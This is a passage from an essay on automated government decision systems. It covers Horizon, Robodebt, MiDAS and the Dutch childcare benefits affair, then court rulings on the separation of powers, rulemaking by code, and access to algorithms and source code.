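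After Fraser's rulings, the Court of Appeal considered 42 convictions and quashed 39 (Middle Temple, *Abuse at the Post Office*). The court held that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating an unreliable figure as a certain loss and leaving defendants to disprove it.

Individual appeals were too slow for the hundreds of people who remained. The UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* quashed convictions for theft, fraud, false accounting and related offences in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, without a review of each person's guilt. It excluded anyone whose appeal the Court of Appeal had already rejected. In England and Wales, it covered only prosecutions by the Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor. It therefore excluded the benefits department's prosecutions of about 100 subpostmasters,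 which the Post Office had supported. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) found that the department's reviews of those cases were still moving slowly in July 2026. According to a minister's letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026), 611 people have had at least one conviction quashed under the Act.

By the end of July 2026, claimants had received about £1,666 million, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*. The overlap has continued after the prosecutions ended, because the Post Office itself still assesses claims in the largest scheme, where 1,326 are waiting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry recommended that the Post Office's first offers never be lower than an independent panel advises, and that the government set up a permanent public body to compensate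 people wronged by public bodies. In *Government responds to Horizon Inquiry report recommendations*, the UK government promised to consider creating such a body, subject to further review.

The inquiry has not yet published its detailed findings on who knew what. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said the five remaining volumes were still some months away. In the first volume, the inquiry concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

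Role overlap kept the bugs hidden for longer and helped turn them into debts and convictions. It did not cause the bugs themselves, which any large program will have. The Court of Appeal concluded that the Post Office's own interests had influenced how it investigated and what it disclosed. But the court was not persuaded that the Post Office prosecuted people to obtain confiscation or compensation orders, so this is not a clear case of profit from penalties.

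Events in Scotland suggest that an independent prosecutor would not have prevented the scandal. Public prosecutors brought the cases there, and they relied on Horizon too. The Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* identifies 64 convictions quashed under a separate Scottish law, or about 12 for every million people. The 611 people cleared under the other Act come to about 10 per million. The comparison is rough, since it ignores the convictions that courts had already quashed and the number of branches in each country, but it gives no sign that independent prosecutors made much difference. Scottish prosecutors depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu for what they knew about the software, so they could not disclose bugs they had never heard of.

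### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had a figure for the whole year. When the two seemed to disagree and the person could not produce old payslips, the program divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Anna earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job, has no income for 13 fortnights, and correctly receives A$7,800. Her annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Based on that average, she should have received only A$150 a fortnight while unemployed, so the program calculates a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, even though she owes nothing.

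Ben earns the same A$26,000 over 13 fortnights but hides it and claims the benefit throughout that period. He then spends the rest of the year without work or benefits. He was entitled to nothing, so he owes the full A$7,800. The program calculates the same A$5,850 debt for him as for the honest claimant, because their annual income and number of benefit payments are the same. Averaging, which is reliable only when income is steady, therefore charges the honest claimant too much and the dishonest one too little.

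Australia's Department of Human Services designed and ran the Robodebt scheme and handled the first complaints about it. Officials recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or just under A$2,000 each on average, according to InQueensland (2023). The government had planned to save A$4.7 billion, but the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and had advised in 2014 that averaging would require a change in the law. A department outside the operator had therefore checked the idea and found the fatal problem before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) reported on how this advice lost its influence. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* describes the commission's finding that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally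 misled Social Services officials while they prepared a Cabinet submission in 2015.

The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, had also criticised Scott Morrison, who was the minister responsible in 2015 and later became prime minister. It found that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the warning about legislation had disappeared. The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023) reports that he rejected the finding completely. The anti-corruption body later found that he had not acted corruptly.

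The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, had a chance to stop the scheme in 2017. According to Canberra Daily, the anti-corruption body found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, acted corruptly by misleading the Ombudsman during the investigation that year. The body did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, saying it lacked enough admissible evidence. The Ombudsman bore some responsibility too. *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the Royal Commission as saying that the Ombudsman should have seriously considered getting advice from the government's own solicitor, or at least formally recommended that Human Services get outside advice.

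Other checks failed less visibly. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not easily use them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a declaration that her debt was unlawful in November 2019, after the government had conceded the point.

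A class action over Robodebt ended in 2020 with a settlement of A$1.2 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts (The New Daily, 2023). In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quoted the Commission's view that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

An unlawful policy caused most of this harm, and the savings target gave officials a strong reason to protect the policy. A fully independent software tester might well have approved the program, because it divided by 26 correctly and did what its designers wanted. Even candid legal advice might not have been enough, because Cabinet could have asked Parliament to make averaging lawful. Anna would then have been lawfully billed A$5,850 that she still did not owe.

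The overlap probably prolonged the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces a passage in which the Royal Commission described "dishonesty and collusion" to keep others from learning that the scheme had no legal basis. The departments could do this because they controlled the documents the Ombudsman needed. Although the Ombudsman did not answer to them, they could withhold information from it about as easily as from an internal reviewer.

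### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The program compared what claimants and employers had reported to the agency. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using, and allowed ten days for a reply. It could treat a failure to reply as fraud. It also sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, which produced the same mistake as Robodebt. Someone who had worked in April and claimed benefits in June could appear to have hidden June wages.

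Three private companies worked on MiDAS. FAST Enterprises built the main system, SAS Institute supplied fraud-detection software, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project. The agency operated MiDAS and was responsible for its findings. Claimants could appeal to an administrative law judge, but only after learning of the accusation, and some first heard of it when the state took their tax refund.

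The best-known figure for MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from the agency's review of 22,427 cases in which the program alone had found fraud. The agency concluded that about 93% of them did not involve fraud. That rate applies only to those cases, not to all unemployment claims, and some of the people in the 93% may still have received too much by honest mistake. A fuller review in 2017 covered 62,784 fraud findings. Of these, 85% of the 40,195 that the program had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had taken some part. In total, roughly 44,000 findings were false.

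The error rate was much lower when humans were involved, though 44% is still a terrible error rate for findings of fraud. The groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how many mistakes the employees caught.

For most frauds, Michigan charged a penalty of four times the overpayment on top of repayment, so a person accused of fraudulently collecting $2,000 owed $10,000 before interest. Much of the money went into a contingent fund that the agency could use for its running costs. In December 2016 the Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* reported that this fund had grown from $3.1 million to $155 million in five years, and that legislators were taking $10 million from it to help balance the state's budget. Much like the village in *Tumey*, the agency and the legislature both stood to lose money from an honest count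 of fraud cases.

Legal aid lawyers and the claimants they represented exposed the problem. They filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and later that year the agency stopped letting the program find fraud on its own. By 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million.

Claimants waited much longer for anything beyond a refund. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the agency argued that they had sued too late because the deadline ran from the date it sent its notices. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this in 2019, holding that the deadline ran from when the state took the money. In 2022 a divided court held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their due process rights under Michigan's constitution, even though no statute provided that remedy. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later.

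In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants sued the companies and individual officials. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals let the due process claim against the officials proceed. It reasoned that the right to notice and a hearing before the state takes property was already clear, and that using a computer did not make the question new. The court assumed the claimants' allegations were true, so it did not decide what the officials had done.

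Role overlap comes closest to being the cause of the harm in this case. The program flagged discrepancies, issued accusations and entered findings of guilt without anyone looking at the file. A human adjudicator who had to find evidence of intent could not have found it in an unanswered questionnaire. The rule that silence counted against the claimant caused much of the harm, but it could be applied so quickly only because accusation and judgment had become one step. The penalty income is a plausible reason the agency was slow to look for mistakes, though none of these rulings rests on a finding that officials designed MiDAS to make money. Hiring outside developers did not help, because nobody made them responsible for protecting claimants.

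### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount later, so many parents have to repay something. From 2013 it used a machine-learning risk model to score applications and changes to them, and employees then examined the cases with the highest scores. The authority developed and ran the model, stopped payments, demanded money back and ruled on the first round of objections.

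Until 2018, the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for that and other misuse of nationality data. An applicant without Dutch nationality could therefore be more likely to face an inquiry for a reason unrelated to childcare.

Some parents got into trouble mainly because of officials' decisions rather than the model's scores. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to whole groups of their customers, often without evidence against a particular family. Many of the parents who first drew attention to the affair had lost payments in one such investigation.

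The size of the repayments ruined families. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €500 of her own contribution to the cost might have to return the whole €10,000. The authority also often refused payment plans to people it considered seriously at fault. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, pursued their cases for years. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 and recommended compensation, but the wider affair emerged only when journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary inquiry's report of December 2020, blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative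 courts. The government promised each victim at least €30,000, then resigned in January 2021.

The courts' share of the blame suggests that separating roles is not enough. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, was independent of the tax authority, yet it upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years, until October 2019. With the same law and the same judges, a perfectly fair model would have spread the harm more evenly, but the families it selected would have faced the same enormous bills. The overlap of roles was therefore not the main cause of the harm, although it helped to prolong it. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memorandum saying that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not act on it, and parliament learned of it years later.

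Her warning was one of three. Clarke advised the Post Office in 2013 that it had failed to disclose bugs, and Australian officials wrote in 2014 that averaging needed a new law. In each case, someone with legal knowledge had put the problem in writing, and the body concerned could keep the warning to itself. An overseer entitled to see internal legal advice might have ended all three cases sooner. But officials may ask for less advice, or write less of it down, if they expect an outsider to read it. The Post Office's treatment of its minutes shows that this danger is real.

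### The limits of four chosen failures

We chose these cases because they went badly wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often government systems fail or how much role overlap raises the risk. Overlap is so common that most failures would include it even if it did no harm. For example, if 900 of 1,000 government systems had overlapping roles, and 2% of systems failed both with and without overlap, 18 of the 20 failures would involve overlap. Four failures picked at random would then have about a 63% chance of all involving overlap, even though it made no difference to the failure rate.

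Choosing only famous failures could also hide evidence against letting operators vouch for their own accuracy. When an independent tester finds a bad formula before launch, there is no scandal and nobody writes a report about it. An operator who controls all the evidence may never be found out. The four systems also come from countries where claimants could sue, journalists could publish and legislators could demand documents. Similar failures may continue where those things are harder.

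The comparison is also limited because none of the four systems used a language model. Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS mostly followed rules that people had written, and the Dutch model produced scores for employees to act on. The Horizon cases show that a body can conceal faults in ordinary accounting software for nearly two decades, but they don't show whether faults in a language model would be easier or harder to conceal.

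A better test would compare similar systems under different arrangements, with an outsider checking a random sample of decisions from each. That would give the missing error rate for systems that never caused a scandal. Michigan's review came closest because it covered tens of thousands of findings whether or not the claimant had complained, but the agency carried out the review itself.

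## Separation of powers when software sets and applies the rules

Michigan's unemployment agency made the rule that let its MiDAS software turn an unanswered questionnaire into a finding of fraud, applied it to thousands of people, and judged its own case. The old principle against judging one's own case covers only the last of these. The separation of powers covers all three, because it divides the making, applying and judging of law among bodies that can check one another.

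### Madison's doctrine and Sunstein's six rules

James Madison gave the best-known statement of the doctrine in 1788, in number 47 of *The Federalist*, a series of essays defending the draft US Constitution. He wrote that gathering legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands is "the very definition of tyranny", even if the people holding it are elected. Critics had complained that the draft mixed the powers, since the president could veto bills and the Senate would try impeachments. Madison replied that Montesquieu, the French theorist they relied on, had not ruled out a branch having "partial agency" in the work of the others, and had objected only to one body holding the whole power of two branches.

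Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 51 that to keep the branches separate, the members of each needed the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He also wanted them to depend on the other branches as little as possible for their pay, which resembles the distinction the Lords drew in *Dimes* between a subordinate judge and a dependent one. Madison's mechanism relies on people's motives, so if an agency uses one model to decide claims and another to review them, any rivalry has to come from the officials who answer for each model.

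The American law professor Sunstein argues in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* that "separation of powers" covers six separate rules, two for each branch, that bar the legislature, the executive and the courts from exercising one another's powers. He thinks all six are defensible but need qualifying, because each rests on a judgment about how institutions are likely to behave. The British Parliament, for instance, did a court's work when it quashed the Horizon convictions by statute because individual appeals were too slow.

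Government decision systems mainly raise the worry that the executive is making law or judging disputes. Sunstein warns that an executive that rules on the legality of its own regulation is often acting "as judge in its own cause". He would also keep legislators out of law enforcement, so that the state punishes someone only if two bodies agree. After a legislature creates a crime, prosecutors can still decline to bring a case. Sunstein thinks liberty would be in grave danger if the state prosecuted every crime, and software that finds and penalises every breach comes close to that. Sunstein concedes that the second body is no protection if its officials are lazy or corrupt.

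Parliamentary systems divide power differently. In Britain, ministers sit in the legislature and normally control a majority there, so the bodies that make and apply the law partly overlap, while the courts are separate. Until the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, even that separation was incomplete, because the Lord Chancellor was a senior judge, a cabinet minister and the presiding officer of the House of Lords. A British minister who wants legal authority for a formula can usually get it from Parliament, so much depends on whether the courts require the minister to ask for it.

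### How one number can make, apply and settle a rule

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults without enough to live on. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), a High Court judgment, describes how the state checked claims. Applicants could not have more than R624 a month in "income" or "financial support", terms the regulations did not define.

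Suppose Thandi has no earnings. Her sister pays R700 into Thandi's bank account so that Thandi can buy school shoes and books for the sister's son.

The social security agency's automated bank check counts every deposit as income. This is in effect a rule that can disqualify people who handle money for their relatives, although Parliament never voted on it. The program then applies the rule by comparing R700 in deposits with the R624 limit and refusing the claim, and no official asks what the money was for. When the claimant, Thandi, appeals, the regulations forbid her to submit anything she did not give the agency when she applied, such as a note from her sister. The tribunal sees the same R700, so the automated check effectively settles the dispute as well.

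If Thandi had been allowed to submit the note, the tribunal could have disagreed with the agency. That alone would have separated the judging from the rest, even if the agency had kept its definition of income and its bank check.

The rule is harder to find when a risk score is learned from data. Telling developers to look only for overpayments is already a policy choice about whose mistakes matter. The model's weights then amount to many small rules, such as how much a recent change of address should count against a tenant.

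### Code as unauthorised rulemaking

The American law professor Danielle Citron made the classic argument on this subject in *Technological Due Process* (2008). *Automation as Delegation of Power*, by Carnat, summarises it as the claim that automated systems work as de facto delegations of rulemaking power. Statutes and regulations use ordinary language and leave gaps that somebody must fill before a program will run. The programmer's choice then binds everyone whose case goes through the system. If officials had made the same choice openly, the law might have required them to announce it and invite comments. One of Citron's examples was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had built in more than 900 incorrect rules.

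Her argument matters most where a statute lets an agency choose between several reasonable meanings. The agency may have been entitled to choose the one in the code, but it did so without the procedure that would have let others object. If a program instead contradicts a regulation, its results are unlawful, and a court can rule that way without any theory of rulemaking. Many of Colorado's errors were probably of this second kind.

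In *Loper Bright* (2024), as Sunstein explains, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, instead of deferring to any reasonable reading by the agency. The agency's view can still carry weight if the agency considered the question thoroughly and reasoned well, but an interpretation that exists only as a line of code gives a judge no reasoning to weigh. Congress can also give an agency the power to define a term, in which case the agency's procedure becomes the main issue.

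Carnat extends Citron's argument to language models, which agencies can use for a wider range of tasks, with more autonomy and less scrutiny of the training data. If an agency instructs a model to refuse claims "where the evidence is weak", the model has to interpret "weak" in each case, and its interpretation may vary from one file to the next. Giving the model such an instruction looks more like handing over an official's discretion than making a rule.

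Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, call the allocation of welfare by algorithm an act "of rule" and argue that representative institutions must authorise it. They also want individuals to have a constitutional right to resist systems that impose an orthodoxy or intrude on conscience. Courts have given some support to the demand for authorisation, though usually on less ambitious grounds.

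### When a model update is a new rule

If code can be a rule, an agency may have to follow rulemaking procedure to change it. Claimants challenging Arkansas's home-care formula called it "a policy of general applicability and future effect", which is close to how American statutes usually define a rule. Suppose the Housing Support Agency's score stopped payments instead of only selecting households for investigation. Moving the threshold from 2% to 5% would then cut off another 6,000 households, and that change would be hard to call anything but a new rule. As long as the score only selects cases to investigate, an American court would probably treat the threshold as an enforcement priority, which agencies can usually set for themselves.

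Retraining is harder to classify. Suppose the agency retrains the score on last year's cases and keeps the threshold at 2%. The new version still flags 4,000 households, but the old version would not have flagged 1,500 of them. A manager watching only the threshold and the total would not notice the change. Yet if a flag stops payment, 1,500 households lose their allowance because of a change that nobody announced. An update that only makes the program run faster changes nobody's entitlement and needs no public notice.

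Following the full rulemaking procedure for every update would be burdensome. Arkansas requires at least 30 days' notice of a proposed rule, so an agency that retrained its model every month would be consulting the public almost continuously. It might also have to leave a known error in place while it waited.

Whether an update counts as a new rule should probably depend on how much it changes decisions. The agency could run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past cases and treat the update as a new rule if more than 1% of the results differed. The 1% threshold is arbitrary, and a small overall change could still affect only one group, such as tenants with irregular wages. The agency would be tempted to choose test cases that the update barely affected, so somebody else should choose them. For a language model, the agency would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaced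 the model, because otherwise a company with no power to make public rules could change them by accident.

### Four rulings on authority to automate

France's Constitutional Council addressed self-learning programs in June 2018, when senators challenged a new law that allowed public bodies to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The senators argued that officials would be giving up their power to assess individual cases, and that self-learning programs would take over the power to make regulations. The Council held that the law did not give up any rulemaking power, because it only let a public body apply rules and criteria that the body had set in advance.

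The Council upheld the law because it found enough safeguards for people's rights, and it read a demanding condition into those safeguards. The responsible public body must master the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain in detail and intelligibly how it handled a person's case. It therefore may not base a decision solely on a program that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation. Of the four rulings, this one came closest to deciding a separation-of-powers argument about automation, and the argument failed. The condition leaves validation to the public body that runs the system, so it does not address role overlap.

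In February 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link and analyse large stores of data to help prevent crime. Hesse's system used software from the American company Palantir. The Court held that neither law required a sufficiently specific danger before the police could carry out such analysis. It struck down Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its own, within limits, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

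The Court's main ground was the right to informational self-determination, roughly a person's right to control the use of their data. But it also held that the legislature itself must set the essential limits on which data the police may analyse and by what methods. The legislature may leave technical details to the administration if it requires the administration to set general criteria, document them and publish them. This holding rests on the German requirement that serious interferences with rights have a basis in statute. It is narrower than a general ban on combining powers, but it serves one of the same purposes by preventing the police from writing all of their own limits.

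The main issue in the Arkansas case was public notice. For about seventeen years, nurses from the state's Department of Human Services had used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care each disabled person on the programme received. Under the replacement system, described in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Bradley Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2017), a nurse asked the patient 286 questions, and a program used the answers to place the patient in one of 23 tiers. The department had set the weekly hours for each tier, from six to 81, and nurses could not move anyone to another tier. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she could not prepare her own meals.

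The department mentioned the new method in the full proposal, part of a 242-page packet, but not in its notice of the proposed rule. Patients received a letter saying they would "continue to receive the same services", and the department did not mention the change when it sought approval from a committee of legislators. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting seven patients because the department had probably failed to give the notice required by the state's Administrative Procedure Act. The court did not discuss the separation of powers, but the notice requirement serves part of the same purpose by giving patients and legislators a chance to object before an agency's policy binds anyone.

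In May 2018 a trial judge barred the department from using the formula until it had properly adopted a rule. By then the formula was setting the hours of about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). The department proposed an emergency rule, and a council of legislators approved it later the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Emergency rules require neither notice nor public comment. The trial court held the department in contempt but later lifted the ban after finding that the department had properly adopted a new rule. The Supreme Court of Arkansas dismissed the department's appeal as moot in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). One judge dissented in part, writing that the emergency rule had brought back the "exact" method that the trial court had forbidden. An agency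 that loses because it failed to give notice can often try again with the same formula.

South Africa's High Court went further in January 2025. Judge Twala struck down the database and bank checks, the requirement to apply online and the ban on new evidence in appeals. He held that "income" meant regular money from work, business or investments, so a payment like the one from Thandi's sister would not count. Both sides accepted that the government databases were out of date, and the agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. The state argued that it needed the checks to prevent fraud and that no other method could verify income as reliably. Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but he found that the state was using these to keep eligible people out and save money.

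The claimants relied on a fall in approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. But those regulations also tightened the income limit and moved applications entirely online, so the drop doesn't measure the harm done by automated checking alone. The claimants also relied on a 2021 research report suggesting that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That estimate assumed that unemployment records were out of date and that people often moved in and out of work.

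Twala based his judgment on the constitutional rights to equality and social security. He applied the separation of powers mainly as a limit on the court itself. He declared the R370 payment and the R624 threshold invalid because their value had fallen, but left the government to plan the increases, since setting budgets is the executive's job. He also enforced one boundary within the executive, ruling that the Minister of Finance must agree to the spending but may not tell the Minister of Social Development which regulations to write in order to reduce the number of claimants.

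The government appealed. At the August 2026 hearing, it warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet given judgment by 25 November, as Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. A successful appeal could restore some or all of the checks. Even if the High Court's ruling stands, it does not outlaw automation. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, though the state must monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements.

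### Agencies that already combined the powers

Agencies made rules, applied them and decided disputes about them long before they had computers. *Withrow* allowed a medical board to investigate and judge the same doctors, and Sunstein accepts that the American executive exercises "a great deal of" judicial power. One good reason for this arrangement is that a legislature can't sensibly work out how many hours of help a person with quadriplegia needs each week, so it leaves the question to an agency with nurses. A defender of automation can argue that if the agency may lawfully combine these functions when people do the work, moving the work into software should make no constitutional difference.

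This is mostly right as a description of the law. None of the four courts held that an agency breaches the separation of powers merely by letting one program make a rule, apply it and settle disputes about it.

The best reply is that the old combinations of powers were tolerable partly because different people within an agency exercised separate judgment. In Arkansas, one group of officials wrote the policy and a nurse assessed the patient. The nurse could see that Louella Jones needed more help than those officials had expected, and could give it to her. Under the formula, a nurse still asked the questions, but the people who had set the hours for each tier had in effect decided her case before the nurse arrived. The trial court found that an appeal inside the department would have been futile, and Kemp agreed. The agency had lost Sunstein's safeguard of an official who can decline to act,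 along with much of the value of having civil servants who might object.

This reply is persuasive about Arkansas, but it can make the old arrangements sound better than they were. In Michigan, thousands of fraud findings were false even though an employee had some part in them. By the claimants' own account, the Arkansas formula cut hours for 47% of patients and raised them for 43%. Some of the patients who gained may have been getting too little under the nurses, although the change in hours alone doesn't show which assessment was correct. A formula is also easier to inspect than a nurse's habits, because a lawyer who obtains it can enter a client's answers and look for mistakes.

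Software also doesn't force an agency to remove its internal divisions of power. Arkansas could have let nurses override the tier, and South Africa could have let people like Thandi submit new evidence, without changing any code. In both places, people chose to remove the second opinion when they introduced the program. This is fairly good news for claimants, because a judge can strike down a ban on new evidence without understanding how the software works.

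Restoring nurses' discretion has a drawback too, because they may change awards that were correct. Suppose the formula gives the wrong hours to 5% of 8,000 patients, or 400 people, and nurses who can override it correct half of those mistakes. If they also wrongly change 2% of the 7,600 correct awards, they add 152 new mistakes, and the total falls only from 400 to 352. If they wrongly change 3%, the total rises to 428, and patients as a group would have been better off with the formula alone. But if nurses keep adding hours for patients who cannot leave their beds, their overrides give the department a reason to check whether the formula is wrong for all such patients.

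## The right to see how a decision was made

Nurses in Arkansas met their patients, so they could tell when the formula gave someone too few hours of care. A judge or a claimant's lawyer usually sees only what the agency hands over, as Scotland's independent prosecutors did in the Horizon cases. Outside control therefore depends on access to information. People who ask for "transparency" may want notice that an agency used a system, the reasons for one decision, the general logic of the system, or the code or model.

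### Four levels of access

Suppose the Housing Support Agency stops Omar's rent allowance because a program has calculated that he earns too much. If the agency notifies him that a program was involved, he can ask whether the agency had legal authority to automate the decision, and his lawyer can look for other tenants with the same complaint, but he still can't tell whether the decision was right.

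A 2024 memorandum required American federal agencies to give such notice. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that M-25-21 dropped the requirement in April 2025 but kept the inventories, so the government still records which systems it runs but doesn't have to tell the people concerned. The paper also distinguishes an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but creates no enforceable right, so if an agency there failed to tell Omar, he could not rely on the framework in court.

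Omar could check the facts if the agency gave him reasons for its decision. If the letter says the agency counted $900 in wages from a bakery in March, and he has never worked in one, he knows what to dispute. He still doesn't know whether the program has made the same mistake with anyone else.

The general logic is an account of which facts the system uses and how they affect the result. A lawyer can compare it with the law without knowing anything about Omar. An honest account of the Dutch childcare model, for example, would have shown that it used nationality. But the account comes from the agency, and an outsider has to trust that the program follows it.

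An outsider who has the code can check whether the program follows the agency's written rules. The manual might say that payments stop when income goes above $2,000 a month, while the program stops them once income reaches $2,000. The code doesn't show how often the agency gets decisions wrong, because even a correct program gives the wrong result if someone enters another person's wages. To measure that, an outsider needs a sample of past cases and the true facts about them.

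How much access is useful depends on its purpose. Omar would learn more from one honest sentence about the bakery than from 40,000 lines of code, but an organisation checking the program for every tenant needs the code.

### What courts have ordered agencies and companies to disclose

Two European rulings from 2025 seem to disagree about code because different kinds of parties were asking for information. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and said the rest was a trade secret. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was good.

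The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy that right. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Dun & Bradstreet is a private company, but the same EU law covers most public bodies when they make automated decisions.

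Spain's case concerned BOSCO, a government program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the program returns a green or red flag, usually without reasons for a refusal. Civio, a non-profit watchdog, said it had found that the program wrongly refused widows, and in 2018 it asked for the source code. The national transparency council granted Civio access to the technical specification and test results, but not the code. The government argued that the code was its intellectual property and that releasing it would help attackers reach connected databases, which include records of disabilities and domestic violence against women.

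Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, ordered the government to give Civio BOSCO's code in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The court agreed that copyright covered the program, but reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs, which matters much less when the state writes a program for its own public duties. On security, the government presented evidence that disclosure makes the flaws in any program more dangerous. The judges replied that this argument would exempt all software from the access law. They also noted that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

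The judges decided that a description of what BOSCO does was not enough, because nobody could use it to check whether the program followed the regulations. They gave extra weight to Spain's lack of an independent authority to supervise such programs, so a country with a strong supervisor might have less need to release code. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) presents the judgment as applying to any public algorithm that affects people's rights. That reading is fair for transparency in general, but the court said only that transparency may *sometimes* require releasing the code.

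Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities and called the formula behind the cuts a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court made the state disclose it. Richard Eppink, the claimants' lawyer, later said that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records before building the formula because they contained errors or gaps. In 2016 the court held that the budget tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. Giving each person reasons for their cut would probably not have exposed this fault, since the formula could apply bad numbers consistently to everyone.

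In 2019 Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, ruled on a program that had sent teachers to posts far from home. In April it held that the public must be able to know how the program works, including who wrote it, what data it uses and which criteria it prioritizes, and that a judge must be able to review all of this. Nobody could explain why the teachers had received those posts, which the court considered enough to invalidate the procedure. In December it rejected the suppliers' claim to confidentiality, reasoning that companies that supply software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it. The court wanted an explanation in ordinary language, so the Italian standard is closer to disclosing the general logic than to disclosing the code.

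Other courts have left the method secret and considered whether the government may still use the tool. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker would not disclose how it weighed defendants' answers. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after a judge saw a COMPAS report rating him a high risk. The court found no violation of due process because Loomis could see the scores, check the answers behind them and argue that they were wrong, and because the score did not determine his sentence. The court did not order the company to disclose its method, but it required future reports to warn judges that the method is secret and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

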